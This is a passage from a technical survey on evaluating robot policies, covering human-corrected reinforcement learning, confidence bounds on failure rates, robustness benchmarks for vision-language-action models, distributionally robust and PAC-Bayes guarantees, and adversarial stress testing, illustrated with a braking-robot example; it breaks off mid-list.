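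*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the corrections for reinforcement learning instead. The system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises success from camera images. The robot then practises while a person uses a 3D mouse to correct it whenever it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. A low-level controller limits the robot's movements during contact, so even random actions are reasonably safe. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice. Because the robot is trained to succeed at the task rather than to imitate the person, it can become better at it than they are.

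| Task | Training time | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 100% | 29% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 100% | 41% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 100% | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 100% | 2% |

HIL-SERL and imitation learning had the same number of practice runs and a similar amount of human correction. Across all tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded every time, while imitation learning averaged 49.7% and took 1.8 times as long per attempt. The corrections were essential for the harder tasks. When the robot had 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. The share of time under human control fell to zero as training went on.

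This is strong evidence that a few hours of human attention can produce a very reliable policy for a fixed task, but weaker evidence about safety. A policy that succeeds in all of 100 trials could still have a failure rate of about 3%. Luo and colleagues also measured task completion rather than harm, although they report that training didn't damage the delicate computer parts.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applies a similar idea to a vision-language-action model, using a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, each attempt is labeled a success or failure, and an expert can take over to show how to recover from a mistake. A second network learns to predict how far the robot is from success. An action counts as good if the outcome after it is sufficiently better than this network predicted. The model then trains on both good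 and bad actions, with an extra input that marks which is which. Engineers can then set that input to "good" to get good actions from the model.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's hourly completions and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Halving the failure rate makes a robot much more useful but would not by itself make a dangerous robot safe.

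Newer systems try to get more out of each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses a correction to teach the learner about similar actions too, and compares this method with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five real tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) argues that such work doesn't explicitly deal with changes in what the robot sees. A person's corrections cover only the mistakes that occur during training, in the room where the robot is trained.

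### What it costs to supervise

HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL both need someone to watch the robot constantly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the robot call for help, within a set limit. The robot calls when several copies of its policy disagree about what to do, which suggests an unfamiliar state, or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The second test matters because a robot can be likely to fail even in a familiar state, for example when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over. If the limit is 1% of steps, the method sets the threshold for each test so that only 1% of past states would have exceeded it.

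They measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + average length of a takeover).

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. During training, it needed fewer takeovers per attempt (0.88 versus 1.49) but more human actions (44 versus 20). By the formula, it burdens the supervisor less only if each switch counts as more than about 38 steps. However, the formula leaves out the time a person spends just watching, which is HG-DAgger's main burden. On a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

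Ten volunteers then supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 when the volunteers had to watch all three and decide when to step in. Between the robots' calls for help, the volunteers played a memory game. They found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 under the next best method that let the robots call. But they still spent 179 of the 350 steps in each session controlling a robot, and at that rate six robots would take up all of one person's time.

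KnowNo would also take up a lot of people's time in a busy building. If the delivery robot makes 200 trips a day and asks for help on 67% of them, it asks 134 questions. At 30 seconds per question, ten robots would need more than eleven hours of answers a day. People also make mistakes, but KnowNo's guarantee assumes they always answer correctly. If the robot asks in 60% of situations and people get 5% of the answers wrong, a 90% success rate could fall to 87%.

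Help can also come too late, since a robot may travel 6 m in the three seconds a person takes to answer. Plaut argues that the robot should do something cautious until help arrives, such as stopping or switching to a fallback policy. This suits a wheeled robot that asks at the entrance to a corridor rather than when it is already in front of a pallet. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius-Fleet, a system that tries to gain time by predicting failures with a world model and calling a person before they happen.

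Some motions are much too fast for anyone to correct halfway, such as knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Luo and colleagues also taught a robot to do this by giving it 30 demonstrations and then letting it practise alone. After 1.25 hours, it succeeded in all 100 test trials. Practising alone was acceptable because a failed attempt only knocked over a toy tower.

Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many robots for each supervisor. He argues that nobody should deploy robots in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects companies to do so anyway because of commercial pressure.

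A mentor also has to know something the robot doesn't. The cleaner knows which corridor is wet, but a remote operator looking at a camera image may be no better than the robot at judging the floor's grip. In that case the robot learns more by braking hard on open floor than by asking, and the operator can help by checking that nobody is in the way.

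## Measuring failure rates under chosen changes of conditions

A robot's owners will want to know how often it will fail in their building. The most direct way to find out is to choose the changes in conditions that matter there, test the robot under each one and count the failures. For the braking robot, testers might run 50 stops on a dry floor, 50 on a wet one, 50 with a heavy load and 50 in dim light. They don't need a model of the robot or any knowledge of how it learned, but choosing the right changes and running enough trials are both harder than they look.

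### Naming the changes

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR-Gen, a list of changes for testing robot arms that work from camera images and written instructions. Each change is made to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change is visual if the first camera image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be more than one of these, which gives seven possible categories. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini, for example, is all three. Within these categories, the paper lists 22 narrower kinds of change, such as camera viewpoint, object position and new action verbs.

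A wet floor that looks dry is a purely behavioural change, because the robot has to brake earlier but neither the image nor the instruction reveals this. STAR-Gen lists surface friction, but the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built from their list covers 13 of the 22 kinds of change, none of them purely behavioural. They explain that such changes were hard to stage with their tasks, since a robot picks up a heavy carrot in much the same way as a light one. A tester who copied their benchmark would therefore not test for slippery floors, the braking robot's main danger.

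The five-part scheme of Wibowo and colleagues applies to any reinforcement learner. They argue that a claim of robustness should cover only the parts, timing and sizes of change that were tested. None of the studies they selected had tested a change in how the robot's sensors report the same scene, or in how its computer runs the policy. Compressing a trained network to fit a cheaper chip is a change of the second kind, and it can alter the robot's actions without any retraining. The braking robot should therefore be tested with the computer it will use at work.

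### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the robot makes 50 stops on the wet floor and never touches the pallet. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. For a failure rate of 10%, that chance is only 0.5%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. For a failure rate of 2% it is 36%, so the test hardly counts against 2% at all. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound after n trials without failure:

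p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 50 successful stops, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. To show that the robot fails less than once in a thousand stops, the testers need 2,995 stops without a failure, which takes 50 hours at one minute each. Even then, a robot that makes one hard stop in each of 200 daily deliveries could hit something about every five days.

If some trials fail, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. For k failures, this is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. One failure in 50 stops gives a bound of 9.1%, and two give 12.1%. Testers who also want a lower bound allow 2.5% at each end instead. For 15 successes in 20 trials, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 51% to 91%. Intervals this wide are common on real robots because hardware tests of robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials, according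 to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026).

These bounds assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the claim is about. Fifty stops on one wet tile are much better evidence of how the robot behaves on that tile than of how it behaves on wet floors in general. If engineers retrain the robot after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

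Testing more conditions raises the chance that at least one bound is too low. If the testers compute a 95% bound for each of 20 floors, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% among the conditions, which leaves 0.25% for each floor. The bound after 50 successful stops then rises from 5.8% to 11.3%. To bring it back to 5.8%, the robot must make 100 successful stops on every floor, or 2,000 in all.

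### Stopping a comparison early

Engineers often only want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. With an ordinary statistical test, they have to fix the number of trials beforehand. If they check after every trial and stop as soon as the result looks convincing, they will announce too many false improvements. Snyder and colleagues' method, N-SCORE, allows them to check every time:

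1. Start with an evidence score X of 1.
2. Run both policies once and give each a result between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ × (new result − old result), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials.
4. If X reaches 20, stop and conclude that the new policy is better. Otherwise, repeat until the trials run out.

X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting on the new policy. If the new policy is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. Declaring an improvement only when X reaches 20 therefore limits the chance of a false claim to 5%.

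For the braking robot, the result could be 1 for stopping in time and 0 for hitting the pallet. If ξ stays at 0.5, X rises by 50% whenever only the new policy stops in time and falls by 50% whenever only the old one does. Eight wins in a row for the new policy raise X from 1 to 25.6, and the engineers can stop testing.

Snyder and colleagues applied several statistical tests to recorded results from five hardware tasks, for which the original plan required 500 runs. The best sequential test based only on success or failure would have needed 376 runs. N-SCORE, with partial credit for completed subtasks, would have needed 286. On five simulated tasks, the two tests would have reduced the number of runs from 2,000 to 1,280 and 598, respectively. Partial credit helps because failed runs can differ greatly in how many subtasks they complete.

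A comparison doesn't show that either policy is good enough to use. A policy that hits the pallet in 10% of stops would easily beat one that hits it in 30%.

### How far today's policies fall

Trials are easy to run in simulation, so most large tests of changed conditions happen there. Many of them build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Several vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed in more than 95% of LIBERO's standard tests, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that these tests repeat the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start.

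Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, with 50 runs per task. The success rates of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at up to about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm grasped at the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised motions. However, the follow-up benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), notes that such failures don't by themselves prove memorisation.

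Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change and then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. These are the success rates of two of the models before and after each change.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
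| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% |

Moving the outside camera or the arm lowered success rates far more than repainting the room. A camera on the arm's wrist helped a lot, and without it OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 16.8% of runs with a new viewpoint. Rewording the instructions had a small effect, but this is weak evidence of robustness because on one group of tasks the model did about as well with no instruction at all.

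Training on varied examples helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting positions.

Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% on the whole of LIBERO-Plus and 96.2% with new starting positions, where the best models of 2025 were weakest. The model still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements. Overall, the changes raise its failure rate nearly sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12.2%.

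*RoboSeed* (2026) gives raw counts for another recent model, ABot-M0, so error bars can be calculated. The model failed in 65 of 2,000 ordinary runs (95% interval 2.5% to 4.1%) and in 2,003 of 10,030 altered ones (19.2% to 20.8%), so chance can't explain the difference. These intervals apply only to the benchmark's mixture of changes.

LIBERO-Plus makes every change before the run starts, but someone may move the plate while the arm is reaching for it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* therefore includes 22 changes made before a run and 20 made during it. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks kept out of the benchmark's training data. The table shows average success rates for five of the policies.

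| Policy | No change | Changed before the run | Changed during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

Success rates for all 17 policies fell by at least 25 percentage points under the fixed changes and at least 16 under changes during the run. Ordinary scores are a poor guide to which policy copes best with change. FastWAM, for example, beats π0.5 when nothing changes but does worse under both kinds of change. Timing also matters, though neither timing is always harder. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6% of runs when the camera had moved beforehand and in 61% when it moved during the run. When the plate or other target moved, it succeeded in 57% of runs if the move came beforehand and 29% if it came during the run.

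The same benchmark also tested responses to a disturbance. Pausing raised the success rate by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16 points. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered the success rate for all five. Pausing is therefore often a good response even when the goal is to complete the task, though testers should check this for each policy.

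Changes in conditions can cause many more failures together than their separate effects would predict. In one test, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, its success rate under both would be about 65%, but it was only 12.5%. The other four policies tested with this pair scored between 9% and 13%. These rates are close to one in eight, so the combination may have made seven of the eight tasks nearly impossible for every policy. Fei and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with OpenVLA-OFT. Testers therefore can't rely on separate results for, say, dim light and a wet floor to predict performance under both.

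### Running the same episode twice

In most of these tests, the ordinary and altered runs start from different scenes, so differences in scene difficulty can affect the comparison. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running every simulated episode twice with the same objects, starting state and random seed for the policy, and adding the disturbance to only one of the runs.

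They tested one policy, GR00T N1.5, on four long household tasks such as washing lettuce. Each task had 20 starting scenes, and they ran each scene once without a disturbance and once under each of 12 disturbances, for 1,040 runs in all. They included a task only if the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 undisturbed runs, and only four of 16 candidates qualified. Without that rule, they could have blamed a disturbance for failures on a task the policy couldn't do anyway.

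Blurring the camera images had the clearest effect. Success fell from 73.8% to 55.0%, 22.5% and finally 0% as the blur increased. The average success rate can also stay the same when the robot's behavior changes. Turning the outside camera by up to 2° left the overall rate unchanged, but eight of the 80 pairs changed outcome, four from success to failure and four from failure to success.

Pairing also makes each trial more informative. When the camera was turned by up to 6°, 21 successes became failures and six failures became successes, so the success rate fell by 19 percentage points. The standard error of that drop is about 6.1 points with pairing, and would be about 7.4 if the two sets of runs were unrelated. Without pairing, testers would need nearly 50% more runs for the same precision.

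Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. Slight blur and the 6° camera turn each raised the failure rate by 19 points, but the robot failed before its first subgoal in 36% of the new failures with blur, compared with 19% with the camera turn. This difference can help engineers decide what to fix.

### Testing on real hardware

Nobody can reset a real kitchen to exactly the same state, so hardware testers use close matches. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) enlisted evaluators at seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chose their own scene and task. A central server picked two policies, and the evaluator ran them one after the other from nearly the same starting state, without knowing which was which. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which one they preferred.

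To turn these preferences into a ranking, they started from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)).

The model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for how hard each type of task is and how well each policy suits it. They collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. They also ran every policy on every task, 4,284 runs in total, to get a reference ranking. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to this reference than a ranking from conventional tests at a single site was.

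Snyder and colleagues later used RoboArena data to compare four policies, with a Bonferroni correction to keep the overall error rate at 5%. N-SCORE distinguished all four policies after 1,419 runs, while an older sequential test couldn't distinguish two of them after 1,881.

RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own scenes, which makes its tests varied, and its blind comparisons make it difficult for a laboratory to favour its own policy. But the evaluators don't change one thing at a time, so they can't tell how much a new camera position raises the failure rate. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes on a real arm. They varied the table height, the camera position and the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid. Running the policy once in every workable combination for three tasks took 2,331 trials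 of about a minute each.

Few laboratories can do that, so they asked whether 100 well-chosen trials per task would be enough. Their method starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score in every combination. It then picks the combination where another trial should reduce the model's uncertainty most, runs it, updates the model and repeats. The best version used several neural networks and chose conditions where each network was confident but the networks disagreed, a sign of epistemic uncertainty. It typically needed 60 to 80 trials to match the accuracy of 100 random ones. They measured this reduction by replaying their recorded results, so it depends on these three tasks and the 100-trial limit.

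More encouragingly, the loss on their real arm from a new camera position and a new table height together was roughly the sum of the separate losses. One likely reason is that the changes were mild, since the new table height differed from those in training by only an inch.

Two features of the method limit its use for safety. Liao and colleagues ran each combination only once, because the policy behaved consistently when they repeated trials. A position where the arm fails once in 20 attempts would therefore usually be recorded as a success. The method also selects trials for the information they are expected to provide, so the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate, and the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to it.

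### Successful runs that do harm

A robot can have a high success rate and still be unsafe. In LIBERO-PRO, a run succeeds if the goal state occurs at any point before time runs out, so an arm that sweeps a glass off the table and then puts the bowl on the stove succeeds, and an arm that never moves fails even though it does no harm. Liao and colleagues describe benchmarks of this kind as measures of generalisation, not of safety.

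In the bag-lifting test by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter that switched abruptly to a fallback prevented every spill but left the success rate at 38%. A test that counted only successes would have rated it no better than no filter. Safety Gym and the tests of SafeVLA and ShieldVLA avoid this problem by also counting violations.

RoboCasa-Shift, RoboArena and the LIBERO family of benchmarks score success, progress or preference. A fall in success rate from 97% to 37% is therefore a warning about reliability, but it doesn't show whether the robot became dangerous or only failed the task more often. Testers could apply the same changes in conditions and also record collisions, the largest contact force and the closest approach to a person or obstacle.

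Near misses are especially useful because they occur far more often than accidents. Suppose two braking robots each make 50 stops in front of a pallet without hitting it. The first stops 30 cm away on average and the second 6 cm away, and both robots' distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The second robot will hit the pallet about once in 44 stops, and had about a one in three chance of getting through the test without a collision. Testers can see this difference in the recorded distances but not in the collision counts. The distances can't prove that the first robot is safe, because stops on a patch of oil would not follow the same bell curve. N-SCORE can compare policies on such measurements too, since it accepts any result that testers can put on a scale from 0 to 1.

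### Changes that nobody listed

A tester can vary only the conditions that someone has thought of. Gao and colleagues accept that STAR-Gen's 22 kinds of change may be incomplete, but they consider its seven categories exhaustive for robots that work from images and instructions. The categories are exhaustive by construction, yet a tester can still overlook changes within them. An oil patch on the floor, for example, belongs in the behavioural category, but it will go untested if nobody thinks of it.

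RoboArena partly remedies this by letting many people choose the tests, because an evaluator in another city will bring objects and lighting that the designers never considered. Testers can also add surprises from daily use to the list, if someone notices them. Some changes can be hard to notice. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left of a scene 70% of the time. Later it starts on the right 70% of the time, but someone has also mirrored its camera. The mix of starting images is the same as before, so only the robot's movements can reveal the change.

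Even a complete list of changes would not show how often each one occurs. As with the simulated floors in domain randomisation, the average depends on the mix. ABot-M0's 20% failure rate, for example, depends on how many of the 10,030 tests move the camera and how many only repaint the wall. Testers who know how often each condition occurs in the building can weight the results accordingly. Otherwise, they can look for the plausible mixture of conditions in which the robot does worst.

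## Testing against the worst plausible conditions

Suppose that 90% of the floors in a building are dry, 9% are wet and 1% are oily. The braking robot fails to stop in time in 1% of its stops on dry floors, 10% on wet ones and 60% on oily ones. Its average failure rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.4%.

Oily floors make up 1% of the building's floors but cause a quarter of the failures. If a leaking forklift turns another 2% of the floors from dry to oily, the average failure rate rises to 3.6%, even though the robot has not changed.

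Some researchers conclude that an average is the wrong measure, because most of the harm happens in unusual conditions and nobody knows how often those occur. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the same problem for self-driving cars, where dangerous events are too rare for ordinary methods to learn much about them. One remedy is to calculate how high the failure rate could go if conditions differed from those in the test. Another is to search for conditions that make the robot fail.

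### The worst mixture within a given distance

To calculate a bound, testers start from a reference distribution P, their best estimate of how often each condition occurs. They also choose a radius ρ, which limits how far the real distribution may be from P. The worst-case expected loss is then

R(ρ) = max over all Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E[loss(c)], with condition c drawn from Q.

In the floor example, the loss is the failure rate. Choosing the policy with the lowest R(ρ) is *distributionally robust optimisation*.

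The result depends on how the testers measure distance. *Total variation* is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a tenth of the probability may move, the worst change is from dry floors to oily ones, which raises the failure rate on each changed floor by 59 percentage points. The building is then 80% dry, 9% wet and 11% oily, and the robot fails in 8.3% of its stops.

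*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the two probabilities of each condition:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) × ln(Q(c)/P(c)).

The building with 11% oily floors is 0.17 from the reference by this measure. The worst building within 0.17 has a failure rate of 8.4%, so the two measures nearly agree here.

The distance measures disagree if nobody has ever recorded an oily floor. Suppose the records show 91% dry floors and 9% wet ones, and the robot fails in 1.8% of its stops on average. For any Q that includes oil, computing the KL divergence from P means dividing by zero, so the divergence is infinite and no finite radius includes Q. Within a KL radius of 0.17, the worst case is that 29% of the floors are wet and the robot fails in 3.7% of its stops. Total variation allows new conditions but treats them all as equally far away. A tenth of the floors could become open lift shafts as easily as damp patches,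 so the worst-case failure rate is 11.7%.

*Wasserstein distance* is the amount of probability that moves multiplied by how far it moves. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another. Testers could measure how far apart two floors are by their braking decelerations, which are 2 m/s² on dry floors, 1.5 on wet ones and 0.5 on oily ones. With ρ = 0.05, either 10% of the floors can change from dry to wet (0.10 × 0.5) or 5% can change from wet to oily (0.05 × 1.0). If these are the only three kinds of floor, the second change is the worst possible and raises the failure rate from 1.8% to 4.3%. Wasserstein distance therefore allows conditions that nobody has recorded, but fewer floors can change if the new condition is very different from the old.

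*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) compares three measures of distribution shift using objects of different lengths. Suppose a robot has trained on objects up to 1 m long. The Wasserstein distance from the training objects is 1 m for objects of 1 to 2 m, and 2 m for objects of 2 to 3 m. For both groups, KL divergence is infinite and total variation is at its maximum of 1.

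Wasserstein distance also gives a simple upper bound:

R(ρ) ≤ E[loss under P] + L × ρ,

where L limits how fast the loss can change as conditions change. Between wet and oily floors, the failure rate rises by 50 points per m/s², so the bound is 1.8% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.3%, which is exactly the worst case. But testers who had tried only dry and wet floors would estimate L as 18 points and get a bound of 2.7%, which is too low. SafeOpt's value of L has the same weakness.

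The distance measure must also capture what matters for the task. If testers compared floors by colour, a floor with a clear film of oil would count as identical to a clean one. Zhu and colleagues warn that a badly chosen measure can make the method fail.

### The average over the worst tenth

Testers can avoid choosing a distance by asking how the robot performs in its worst conditions. *Value at risk* at level α is the lowest threshold that the loss stays at or below with probability α. In the original building, value at risk at the 90% level is a 1% failure rate because dry floors make up 90% of the total, and it would still be 1% if the robot crashed every time it encountered oil.

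*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) doesn't have this blind spot, because it averages the loss over the worst 1 − α of conditions. Here, the worst tenth consists of all the wet and oily floors, and the average failure rate there is

(0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 60%) / 0.10 = 15%.

If the robot crashed every time it met oil, CVaR would rise to 19%. Chriat and Sun (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use an equivalent formula that a computer can optimise easily:

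CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(loss − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The best η in this example is the value at risk, 1%, and the formula again gives 1% + 14% = 15%.

CVaR is itself a worst case over distributions. The 15% figure is the highest average failure rate possible if no kind of floor becomes more than ten times as common as in the reference. But CVaR can't account for a floor that is missing from the records, because ten times zero is zero. Chriat and Sun therefore calculate the worst CVaR over all distributions within a Wasserstein radius. They built this into a safety filter that uses a control barrier function, and in simulation it kept its safety guarantee when the noise shifted.

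### Guarantees for places the robot has never seen

These calculations assume the failure rate on each floor is known. In practice, engineers estimate it from a limited number of trials, and a policy usually does better in the environments it trained in than in new ones. Confidence bounds on counts avoid this training advantage by using fresh trials. *PAC-Bayes* ("probably approximately correct") bounds let engineers use the same environments both to train a policy and to guarantee its performance elsewhere.

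Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied these bounds to robots. Before looking at any data, the engineers choose a distribution P₀ over possible policies. Training then produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy at random from P. With N training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[ (D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ].

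The square-root term accounts for the possibility that policies did well in training by luck. If training moves P far from P₀, it may have selected policies that only happen to suit the training environments, so the bound increases with D(P‖P₀). For example, if P₀ gives 50 policies equal probability and training settles on one, D(P‖P₀) is ln 50, or about 3.9. With δ = 1%, the square-root term then adds 24 percentage points to the training cost for 100 environments, but only 2.6 points for 10,000.

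Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground robot that drove at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders, choosing among 50 simple steering rules. With 100 training environments and a tighter version of the formula, they could guarantee a collision rate of at most 17.8%, and the true rate was about 8.7%. With 10,000 environments, the guarantee improved to 9.6% and the true rate was 8.3%. They also used 1,000 simulated environments to train a policy for a small drone, guaranteed to avoid collisions at least 88.6% of the time. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 flights are few, and the guarantee covers only simulated environments.

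The bound assumes that the training environments are independent draws from the distribution the robot will face, that the cost has a known maximum, and that the policy can be run in every training environment, usually in simulation. Nobody has to write down the distribution, which is an advantage in a cluttered building.

Majumdar and colleagues relaxed the first assumption by extending the bound to every distribution within a stated KL divergence of the training distribution. They trained the robot among mostly thin cylinders and tested it among cylinders with radii 11 cm larger on average. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.082.

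| Training environments | Ordinary guarantee | True collision rate, same conditions | Robust guarantee | True collision rate, larger cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 5.4% | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 5.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

With 10,000 environments, even the robust policy hit larger cylinders more often than the 6.6% limit in the ordinary guarantee, so the extension is necessary. But the robust guarantee is more than twice the true collision rate, and more data would hardly help, because a divergence of 0.082 allows a collision rate of about 17% for a policy that collides in 5.5% of its training environments. The worst distribution within that distance concentrates on the layouts where this policy collides, while the researchers' larger cylinders were a much milder change.

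*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* uses Wasserstein distance instead. Herceg and Antunes (2026), its authors, object that the earlier method adds the same penalty for shift whatever the policy does. Their bound is

worst-case expected loss ≤ average training loss + L × ρ + a complexity term,

where L is the sensitivity of the particular controller. Training can therefore lower the bound by choosing a controller that reacts less strongly to disturbances. The loss also no longer needs a known maximum, although its random variation must have thin tails, much like a bell curve.

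They tested the method on a simulated system with a position and a speed, over ten time steps. The radius ρ was 0.08, and the typical disturbance over a whole run was about 0.09 in size, so they allowed for a substantial shift. When they shifted the average disturbance, the loss exceeded the ordinary bound at every training set size they tried. The robust bound held each time, and the robust controller also had a lower loss.

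Their practical method still needs a linear system with known equations, where disturbances are added to the motion. A wet floor changes the equations themselves because it changes how strongly the brakes act. Herceg and Antunes leave such errors to future work, so the method can't yet give the braking robot a guarantee for wet floors.

### Training on environments built to be difficult

In 2021, Ren and Majumdar used the worst case for training. Their method, DRAGEN, creates new environments in which the current policy does badly. For a grasping robot, each environment is an object, and the method repeats the following steps:

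1. A neural network compresses each object's shape into a short list of numbers, from which it can rebuild the shape.
2. A second network learns to predict from these numbers how hard the object is for the current policy to grasp.
3. The program changes the numbers to make the predicted difficulty rise, with a penalty for moving far from the original object.
4. It rebuilds the new shapes, adds them to the training set and trains the policy again.

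The penalty in the third step replaces a fixed Wasserstein radius. Because the program changes the compressed description rather than individual surface points, it tends to produce realistic objects, such as mugs with smaller openings.

In tests on a real arm with 40 household objects, three DRAGEN policies grasped 97.5%, 97.5% and 95% of the objects. Three policies trained by domain randomisation, which added objects randomly assembled from simple shapes, each grasped 90%. Policies trained without added objects grasped between 82.5% and 85%. The random objects were often unrealistic, and in simulation they made the robot slightly worse at grasping its original training objects. The choice of added objects therefore seems to matter, although DRAGEN's lead of 5 to 7.5 percentage points over domain randomisation is only two or three objects out of 40.

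Later work still alternates between finding failures and training on them. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) generates dangerous traffic scenarios and trains self-driving cars on them. It searches for these scenarios by changing the other vehicles' entire paths, with a KL penalty that keeps the paths close to normal driving.

### Searching for the likeliest accident

A search for failures can easily turn up accidents that would never happen, such as a pedestrian who leaps sideways at 40 km/h. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable failure instead. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the robot's surroundings:

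1. The learner chooses what happens next around the robot, such as where a pedestrian steps or how large a sensor error is.
2. The simulator carries out that choice and lets the robot respond with its own policy.
3. The simulator reports how probable the choice was and whether the robot has failed.
4. The learner receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward. If the run ends without a failure, it also receives a large penalty.

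Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the learner gets the highest total reward by finding the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It can do this without information about how the robot's policy works.

Suppose the braking robot drives at 1.73 m/s. In 5% of runs a pallet comes into view 1 m ahead, and in 20% the distance reading arrives 0.1 s late. If the floor is wet, the robot can just stop in time, but a late reading uses up another 17 cm and it hits the pallet. If the floor is dry, it stops in time even with a late reading, and on oil it always hits the pallet. With the same shares of floors as before, the two likeliest accidents have these probabilities:

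- Wet floor, pallet, late reading: 0.09 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0009.
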